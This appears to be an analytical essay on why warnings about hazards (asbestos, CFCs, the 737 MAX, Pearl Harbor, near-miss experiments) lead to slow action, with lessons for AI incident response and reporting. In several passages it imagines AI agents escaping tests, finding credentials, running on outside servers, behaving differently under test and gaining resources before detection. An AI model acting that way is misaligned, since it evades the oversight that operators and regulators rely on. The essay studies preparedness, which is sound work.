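The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces fourteen hazards from the first warning to the measures that followed. The agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898 for asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders used as insulation, and to 1974 for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

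| Step | Asbestos in Britain | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1974 |
| First binding limits | 1931 | 1978, in the United States |
| Scientists accept the link to the most alarming harm | 1964 | Late 1987 |
| Government or treaty members agree on a full ban | 1998 | 1990 |

Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs and reported that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored such reports, though nobody had refuted them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the patient's claim. The doctor also said the disease was now less likely because factories were taking more care over dust.

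For most of the twentieth century, companies and officials answered evidence of asbestos disease by saying that factories had since become cleaner. They could say this because the diseases appear ten to forty years after exposure, so the evidence always reflected past conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". An AI developer can give a similar reply within weeks of an incident if it has already replaced the model that failed.

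Even solid evidence led to weak rules. A British government survey in 1930 found lung disease in 66% of asbestos workers with at least twenty years in the job. The regulations of 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although people who worked with the finished products were at greater risk, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months of exposure, but Britain took another 34 years to adopt a ban. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

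North American insurers had acted much sooner. By 1918 they were refusing to insure asbestos workers, because they expected to have to pay for the workers' illnesses. The manufacturers left most of those costs to workers, their families and the health service.

Governments acted on CFCs before they could see the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A University of Leicester chronology lists the American ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1978, a voluntary European limit on production in 1979 and United Nations work on a treaty from 1981. Twenty countries signed a framework convention in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone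 Layer*, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 called for a 50% cut in CFCs by 2000. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by that year.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, treats the ozone hole as the warning shot that ended ten years of successful industry lobbying. But the Open University points out that governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some of the negotiators say the hole played little part. If those negotiators are right, the best-known success credited to a warning shot came largely from acting on a theory.

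Substitutes help explain the difference in speed, but only if we also consider who would sell them. Substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, but the asbestos companies' cartels worked to keep them from spreading. The Option Space reports that DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, came to support regulation because it had developed profitable alternatives. Few companies made CFCs, so it mattered a great deal when even a few changed their position. The CFC treaty could also start with modest cuts and become stricter as chemists solved the remaining problems.

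The treaty on CFCs came thirteen years after the 1974 warning, which was quick for diplomacy, but nobody knew in 1974 whether that would be quick enough. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around the 2060s. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its products, the damage would have been far worse before anyone understood it. Farman, one of the scientists who discovered the ozone hole, credits "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

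### How common false alarms were

A ban on asbestos in 1900 would have rested on thin evidence, and a government that always acts on thin evidence will sometimes restrict something harmless. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*, examines how often this happens, using 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. It counts a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and scientists had since become highly confident that the suspected risk didn't exist.

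Four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the rest, no government had regulated, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that critics exaggerate, but it doesn't give the rate at which warnings prove false, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, not a sample of all warnings. The count also depends on the standard of proof, since the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than thirty if every unsettled case proved harmless. One of those cases, mobile phones and brain cancer, looks more like a false alarm than it did in 2013, because a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link. The definition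 also leaves out alarms that do harm without leading to regulation. No government restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small 1998 study suggested a link to autism, but many British parents refused it.

One of the four genuine false alarms looked reasonable at the time. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and American health officials believed that a new strain always led to a major epidemic. They also remembered that in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and in December the government stopped the campaign because some of the forty million people vaccinated by then had developed a rare form of paralysis.

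One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. That would have cost almost as much but harmed nobody. The head of the federal disease centre thought distributing it at that point would take too long, a fair objection after the 1957 flu pandemic. When evidence is weak, a stockpile is a good option only if people can use it within the response window.

### When a disaster leads to a law

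Warnings about asbestos built up over decades, whereas a disaster can put a problem on front pages in a day. Even this publicity often changes nothing. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes only when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood favours it, all at the same time. This "policy window" is brief, so it mostly benefits those who already have a proposal.

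Sudden, widely known events of this kind are called focusing events. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares four types in the United States: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland reports on his Scholars Strategy Network profile that heavier news coverage and greater damage generally go together with more political attention, but that the politics afterwards differ substantially between fields.

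MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the book compare what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. Witnesses discussing a particular disaster talked mainly about relief for the victims. When no particular event was at issue, earthquake witnesses talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. In a student summary of the book, Mowl attributes the difference to a broad and cohesive coalition of earthquake specialists. Without such a group, a disaster is more likely to lead to payments to victims than to prevention.

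The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the standard example of a disaster that produced a law. On 24 March 1989 the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil. Congress had tried and failed for about fifteen years to agree on a national oil-spill liability law. Eisner (2014) notes that it had even copied parts of the existing oil-spill rules into its 1980 law on toxic waste without reforming the rules themselves. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

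Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, warns against attributing the law to the spill alone, because other short-term and long-term factors also contributed. The timing supports this, since the law took about eighteen months even though Democrats, Republicans, the industry and environmental groups agreed it was necessary (Mulkern, 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill*). The act required tankers to have double hulls, and the changeover then took 25 years, according to E&E News. If an AI law took as long to be signed after an accident, the length of task that agents can complete would double almost six times in the interim, at METR's doubling time of 89 days, and any changeover would only begin after that.

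A larger disaster doesn't necessarily produce a stronger law. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people and releasing far more oil than the *Exxon Valdez*. Regulators issued new drilling rules, but Congress never passed a comprehensive law on offshore safety.

The Three Mile Island accident changed the regulator and the industry more than it changed the law. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted. Almost no radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people fled. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning, and by December the power companies had founded an institute to inspect and compare one another's plants. They had good reason to act quickly, because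 another accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

People can easily credit a disaster with a change that was already under way. Many also blame the accident for the long halt in American reactor construction, but Hansen and Tickner show that the decline had started earlier. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects and cancelled nine, mainly because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

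The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. Within nine months of that accident, the industry created one of the more respected systems of self-regulation. It acted this time because the whole country had watched a partial meltdown. This response contradicts Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure", by which an industry that ignored Davis-Besse should have mishandled the next accident too.

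*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* examined votes in Congress on new regulation after five disasters, including Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez*. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills connected with the disasters. This contradicts the idea that shock alone wins over opponents, but it doesn't prove that disasters make laws less likely, because a disaster may bring stricter bills to a vote than Congress would otherwise have considered.

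A near miss is occasionally enough to change the rules. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of safety. When the press reported her refusal in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and a much stronger version became law in October. Americans had escaped most of the harm, but they had seen it in photographs from Europe.

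### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can ground an aircraft in a day without waiting for a new law, but after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash they took four and a half months to decide to ground the model.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led new flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told airline pilots that the software existed. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft's flight the previous evening. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the motor that moved the tail, and the crew landed safely. But their written report left out much of what had happened, and the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

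Within about a week of the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault. Much of the early discussion was about Lion Air's maintenance and crew. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about fifteen fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

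On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the plane had moved in a similar way to Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX that had crashed in October 2018. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, and Congress changed the rules for certifying new aircraft that December.

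An example with invented figures shows why the Ethiopian crash was so much more persuasive than the Lion Air crash. Suppose that after the first crash an official saw a 20% chance that the design was at fault. The chance of another crash of the same kind within five months was 20% if the design was at fault and one in a thousand if it wasn't. A second crash would raise the official's estimate to 98%, but five months without one would lower it only to about 17%, so officials could learn little by waiting unless more people died.

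They could have learned more by examining the software, which relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly override the pilots. The FAA's December estimate was also already alarming before the second crash. An AI company faces the same choice when it has to decide whether an agent's escape from a test was a local configuration error. It can test the model again under different conditions, or leave it running and see whether another agent escapes.

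### Warnings that arrived and were not acted on

In the 737 MAX case the evidence had reached the right agency. Historians of military surprise have long studied cases like this. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) showed that the United States had plenty of information before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. It was reading Japan's diplomatic code, and on 27 November it had sent its commanders in Hawaii a war warning. The army commander expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. Radar operators detected a large formation of aircraft about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer on duty assumed it was a group of American bombers due from California.

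Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, the much larger amount of information that points elsewhere. Before Pearl Harbor, other messages had suggested attacks on the Philippines, the Soviet Union or the Panama Canal, and the signals stood out only after the attack. Boettiger and Hastings object for the same reason to judging early-warning indicators only by systems that collapsed.

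Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the leaders who receive the analysis usually cause the worst ones, because ambiguous evidence lets them keep their existing beliefs. Each remedy also has drawbacks. Analysts who always assume the worst raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. In the spring of 1973, Israel put its forces on alert against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. When signs of an attack appeared again that autumn, Israel's intelligence chief thought war was unlikely, and the government ordered full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

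If Betts is right, better monitoring of AI agents will reduce these failures but not eliminate them. An organisation that expects to miss some warnings needs defences that work without warning, such as limits on what an agent can access even when nobody suspects it.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

One country's law may do little about a danger that crosses borders. The Option Space compared several crises and proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. Chernobyl met all five, but the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did not meet all five, even though it had the same maximum severity rating.

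| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted institution already exists | Yes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with both Cold War blocs as members | Yes, the IAEA again |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes, fallout over much of Europe | Barely |
| Political interests align | Yes, under a new Soviet policy of openness | No, the United States and others opposed a binding change |
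| A solution is ready | Yes, IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Partly, a Swiss proposal from 2013 to amend an existing treaty |

Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted two binding conventions. Fukushima led to a non-binding action plan and, in 2015, a non-binding declaration.

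The conditions fit both accidents, but this is a weak test because The Option Space derived them partly from Chernobyl and mentions Fukushima as a contrast. It calls them a rough map, not a predictive model. Political alignment is also hard to judge in advance, and once an agreement is reached, it is easy to conclude that interests must have been sufficiently aligned.

The 1986 conventions oblige countries to report accidents that could affect others and set out how to request and offer help, but they don't require safer reactors. A binding convention on reactor safety came eight years later, in 1994. That delay is closer to the thirteen years for ozone or the more than three years that countries spent negotiating a pandemic agreement after COVID-19. A serious AI incident might similarly lead to a quick agreement on reporting incidents, with limits on the systems themselves coming years later,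 if at all.

The Option Space argues that AI starts from a worse position than nuclear power did in 1986. According to the paper, no body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical expertise and diplomatic standing, and the causes of AI incidents are likely to be harder to establish. It therefore recommends using smaller incidents to practise and to prepare measures that governments could adopt quickly after a larger one.

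### Which disasters people remember

Almost all of these cases are famous, and disasters usually become famous because they changed something or because somebody failed conspicuously. The European Environment Agency's first volume contains only hazards that officials were slow to control. The Option Space chose well-documented crises often mentioned in debates about AI. Few people would know about the valve at Davis-Besse if Three Mile Island had not melted down eighteen months later. Histories rarely cover chemicals that harmed no one because a cautious regulator refused them. Studies that compare many events of one type, as Birkland's did, are less exposed to this selection bias, but they measure attention and hearings more easily than safety.

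Hindsight also affects the choice of starting date. Historians who treat Deane's 1898 report as the first credible warning about asbestos know that it was correct, but officials at the time didn't, and the report named three other dusty occupations besides asbestos work. Counting from 1898 therefore probably exaggerates how slowly the government acted on what it could have known. The government survey of 1930 is a fairer starting point, and Britain still took 68 years from then to adopt a ban.

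## Experiments, exercises and surveys on reacting to warnings

Experiments avoid the selection bias in histories of famous disasters because the experimenter decides who receives a warning and can count everyone who ignores it.

### Smoke in a waiting room

In his argument about fire alarms, Yudkowsky cites *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life and first asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke drifted in through a wall vent. The researchers watched through one-way glass and stopped the session after six minutes if nobody had come out to report the smoke, which by then was thick enough to obscure vision.

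| Who was in the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 sessions (75%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 sessions (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 sessions (10%) |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students on their own, at least one would have reported it in 98% of those sessions (1 − 0.25³). Students with others took about 20 seconds to notice the smoke, compared with five for those alone, but the delay hardly mattered. How they interpreted the smoke mattered more. Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or a "truth gas". Each had looked at the others, who were also trying to appear calm, and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

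The groups were few, and smoke from a vent is ambiguous. Later research on clearer emergencies is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Each person in a crowd may still be more hesitant than they would be alone, but according to *Bystander Effect*, an overview of the subject, the larger number of people usually more than makes up for this.

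An early sign of trouble with an AI agent is more like the smoke than a street fight, because it is ambiguous. Several engineers may see the same odd lines in a log, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that the lines are harmless. Having more witnesses also helps less when none of them can stop the danger alone. One bystander can break up a fight, but an engineer who raises the alarm about a model usually needs a manager to agree before anyone stops it.

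Experiments give some support to Grace's claim that a few early voices make it easier for others to speak. In the experiments Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), people judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors in about 37% of trials. When one actor gave the right answer, they made about a quarter as many errors. However, people risk nothing by speaking up about a line, whereas an engineer who delays a product launch may be penalized for it.

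### Danger narrowly escaped

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that near misses often make people less cautious, even though they reveal a danger without causing the harm. The study asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), which Dillon and Tinsley wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the scenario. The manager was in charge of an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, had left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some participants read that the mission went well, others that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position, and others that the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost.

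The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, and two of them differed only in whether luck saved the spacecraft. Participants still rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems, and both clearly higher than the one who lost his spacecraft. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a lucky escape.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

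Some of this could be sound reasoning. If the 40% figure came from two failures in five storms, three more storms without damage would lower it to two in eight, or 25%. But Dillon and Tinsley conclude that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily giving a lower probability of failure. They separate this felt risk, which comes from association, from the statistical risk that people calculate using rules. If they are right, repeating the correct probability to people who have just had a near miss will not make them more careful.

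Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a related study in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or a possible hurricane. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who knew of an earlier near miss without any damage were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who knew nothing about earlier storms. They had become more optimistic, though their general willingness to take risks had not changed.

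The effect reverses when the account of the event emphasizes the harm that nearly occurred. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as one that didn't. The pattern held for decisions about household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two readings "vulnerable" and "resilient". She thinks they change how bad people expect the consequences to be but leave their estimates of the disaster's likelihood much the same.

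These experiments support Gwern's point that people infer a warning shot from an event rather than simply observe it. If an AI agent got out of a test and found a password to a hospital's records that had expired the day before, the company could truthfully report either that the agent obtained no patient data or that it would have had every patient's file a day earlier. The experiments suggest that the second account would make readers more cautious, but the company has an obvious reason to publish the first. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, and an alarming account could make a trivial event look serious.

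Whether the agent's failure was a near miss in this sense depends on its cause. Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, excluding disasters that somebody averted by a last-minute effort. A failure caused by an expired password fits this definition because it was luck. If a monitoring tool had cut the agent off as designed, the company would have some reason to feel safer, provided it had checked that the tool would work again.

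Most of these results come from hypothetical scenarios, but De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) studied a real storm in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. They surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas in Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to hit the state, and questioned 255 of them again some months after it had missed. People worried less about flooding the second time. This fits the near-miss effect but doesn't establish it, because people would worry less once a hurricane had gone anyway. Only 12% of the people approached for the first survey took part, and nearly half of those who did were 65 or older.

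False alarms seem to do less damage than one might expect. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home for the first, which struck North Carolina instead, but that false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about the second. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. An organisation that warns about AI could therefore probably tolerate some false alarms, especially if it states how confident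 it is in each warning.

### Whether news of an AI incident changes minds

Much of the debate about warning shots assumes that an AI incident would increase public support for regulation. No published survey experiment appears to have tested this directly by randomly assigning people to read about either a real AI incident or something else, then comparing the two groups' support for regulation.

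The closest evidence comes from three experiments on headlines, with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained much greater. This suggests that reading can change opinion to some extent, but the effect may not carry over to incidents. A headline about what AI might do is a prediction, while an incident is an event that readers can explain away as a bug. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily mean support for a particular law.

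The missing experiment would be cheap to run. If about half the public supports a rule, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in support at the usual significance level. A third group could read the "vulnerable" version of the same incident, to test whether the near-miss findings carry over to AI. Opinion polls taken before and after a real incident are a poor substitute, because other AI news appears in the same weeks and the people who followed the incident most closely were probably already worried.

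Even a large effect on opinion would need to last, because a law that takes eighteen months to pass needs support long after the news has faded. Experiments usually measure opinion minutes after people read the text.

### Readiness after the warning

People who take a warning seriously still need a way to act on it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examined preparations for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. The biggest gap it describes is between detection and response. AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who recognised such an incident in ten minutes might spend days persuading others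 that it was an emergency.

Detection is also weak, because it depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, hold regular exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

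Governments show a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assessed 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, on 22 indicators. The table shows how many countries have relatively stable arrangements for each of several steps of the chain.

| Capability | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | about 10 |
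| Notifying other countries and exercising together | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment | 5 |

Two thirds of the countries have arrangements to watch for danger, but only about 40% have arrangements to respond to it. Earlier detection would help countries without response arrangements very little, because they would spend the time it saved working out who should act. Fourteen of the countries have stable membership of international bodies, but cross-border exercises are much rarer.

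The assessors worked from public documents dated up to 31 August 2026, so they measured published arrangements, not performance. Countries get credit for published plans even if nobody has tried them, and no credit for secret plans, however well rehearsed. The World Internet Conference also warns against treating the results as a ranking or applying them to countries outside the sample.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should prepare for each phase of an emergency. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. It proposes that regulators require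 developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and to commit in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. One Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, already uses "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

Such commitments could shorten the reaction lag, because a company would not have to start debating the right safeguard after a test result came in. But most of the proposal covers prevention and monitoring. It compares its focus to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. A country that adopted it would still need a procedure for responding to an agent already running on other people's computers.

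### What exercises reveal

In a tabletop exercise, participants explain how they would respond to an invented emergency as the organisers reveal each new development. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal one on AI in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A second, that September, simulated an attack on an AI system in the financial sector. The main public result was a guide to voluntary information sharing between companies and agencies (*JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, 2025). Such sharing helps because each company sees only its own part of an attack. The guide doesn't report how long participants took to contain an incident, which is the figure required for the containment inequality.

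*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between teams destabilise the simulated world, and saw that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. These are their impressions, and there was no comparison group. The observations are consistent with Tan's model, but the designers built competition into the game.

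Public health has a longer record, so its exercises can be compared with what followed. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which officials from 19 federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that travellers had brought from China. Agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, the response had too little money, and states struggled to obtain masks and ventilators. A draft report described these problems in October. Three months later, the United States recorded its first case of COVID-19, and the same problems appeared.

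The exercise predicted very well where the response would stall but did little to prevent it. Three months was too short to rebuild a stockpile, although it might have been long enough to settle who was in charge. An exercise shortens the reaction lag only if somebody with a budget has to fix the problems it finds. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments learn from health exercises such as Polaris II. In that exercise, held in April 2026, the World Health Organization tested information flows, staff mobilisation and cross-border coordination.

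### Preparing the response in advance

Much of a typical reaction lag passes before anyone applies the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company responding to a new kind of attack spends three days choosing a measure, four getting approval, two building the tool and one putting it to use. If it had chosen and approved the measure beforehand, the lag would shrink from ten days to three. For a harm that doubles every two days, this avoids three and a half doublings, so the harm is about an eleventh as large when the measure takes effect. Automatic trading halts go further, because they require no decision on the day.

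A prepared response can help quickly. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen South Korean specialists had worked through a scenario in December 2019 in which a family came home from China with an unknown pneumonia. They developed a method for finding the cause, which helped the country have a test for the COVID-19 virus ready within weeks. South Korea had also learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related disease, so the exercise only partly explains the speed.

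The plan may fit the wrong incident. Britain had prepared extensively for an influenza pandemic, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's strategy was mainly about coping with an outbreak and included too little on preventing one from spreading. A company that has prepared for criminals misusing its model could make a similar mistake if the model itself is the intruder. It might close customer accounts for two days while the agent continued to run on an internal server.

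A wrong plan wastes time only if people follow it before they notice the mismatch. In the example above, a plan that fits saves seven days. If one that doesn't fit wastes three, planning saves time on average as long as the chance of a fit is above 30%, since 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. That threshold rises if people become attached to the plan. Betts observed that leaders interpret ambiguous evidence to fit their existing beliefs, which suggests that people will become attached to a detailed plan.

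Planners are more likely to have the right preparations in place if they focus on things that many different incidents require. Nigeria's emergency centre for polio was useful against Ebola because it had trained staff and a clear chain of command, neither of which depends on the disease. For AI, the equivalents would include a person on call with authority to shut a model down, a tested way to revoke all its passwords at once, and current telephone numbers for the security teams at other companies. These cost little and would help with both an escaped agent and a criminal customer. They would help much less with a gradual harm such as job losses, or with copies of an open-weight model.

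### From volunteers to companies

An AI company can prepare for warnings better than a student in a waiting room can, but it may have more to lose by acting on them. Nobody had made the student responsible for fire safety. A company can put one named person in charge of an alert, which removes much of the doubt about who should act, and it can write down in advance what counts as an emergency. Reporting the smoke would have taken the student only a few minutes, but a company that stops a model may lose revenue every hour and give a rival time to catch up.

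Evidence from a working organisation suggests that such pressure matters. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's research on two decades of anomalies during unmanned NASA flights. Near misses were less likely to be reported when NASA's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals and when it emphasised the importance of the project. These findings are correlations, and NASA doesn't sell spacecraft to the public. But they come from real flights, and they suggest that the near-miss effect seen in the laboratory could be worse where people are under pressure to deliver, because fewer near misses would be reported to anyone who could learn from them.

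Economists have also studied groups whose members must give up money to prevent a shared disaster. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let participants contribute to a common fund, and everyone lost heavily if the total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the exact threshold, groups usually avoided the loss. When they knew only the range it lay in, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made hardly any difference. A 2014 follow-up found that narrowing the range helps only when little uncertainty remains.

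These results suggest that a warning might do more to restrain companies if it shows where the threshold lies, for instance by showing which capability lets an agent defeat a particular safeguard. An incident that shows a catastrophe would be worse than people thought changes little, as Tan's model also predicts. The sums in the experiment were small, but the players' situation was easier than that of AI companies in one respect, because nobody could win a market by crossing the threshold first.

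A failed exercise is more informative than a successful one. The players know that an emergency is coming, so they detect it at once, and shutting down an imaginary model has no real consequences. If they still can't work out who has the authority to shut it down, they probably won't manage in a real emergency either. A team that shuts the model down within minutes has shown that it knows the procedure, but not that its managers would follow it in the week of a product launch. A company could test part of this by ordering an unannounced one-hour shutdown of a real product and measuring how long its staff take to carry it out, much as some firms disable their own servers to check that the backups work.

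## AI incident databases and reporting rules

An AI company can see an incident in its own logs within minutes, but regulators and other companies can't react until somebody tells them. They find out through companies' own announcements, reports that a few laws require, and public databases, which draw mostly on the news.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit a case, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), it accepts any event in which somebody alleges that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news outlets for reports of AI harm. The OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has occurred. An AI agent that escapes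 from a test without doing visible damage will therefore rarely appear in either collection unless the company involved makes the escape public.

The number of cases a database records depends on how often the technology does harm when people use it, how much they use it, and what share of the harm reaches the news. If the number of entries doubles, any of the three may have doubled. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw counts will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common.

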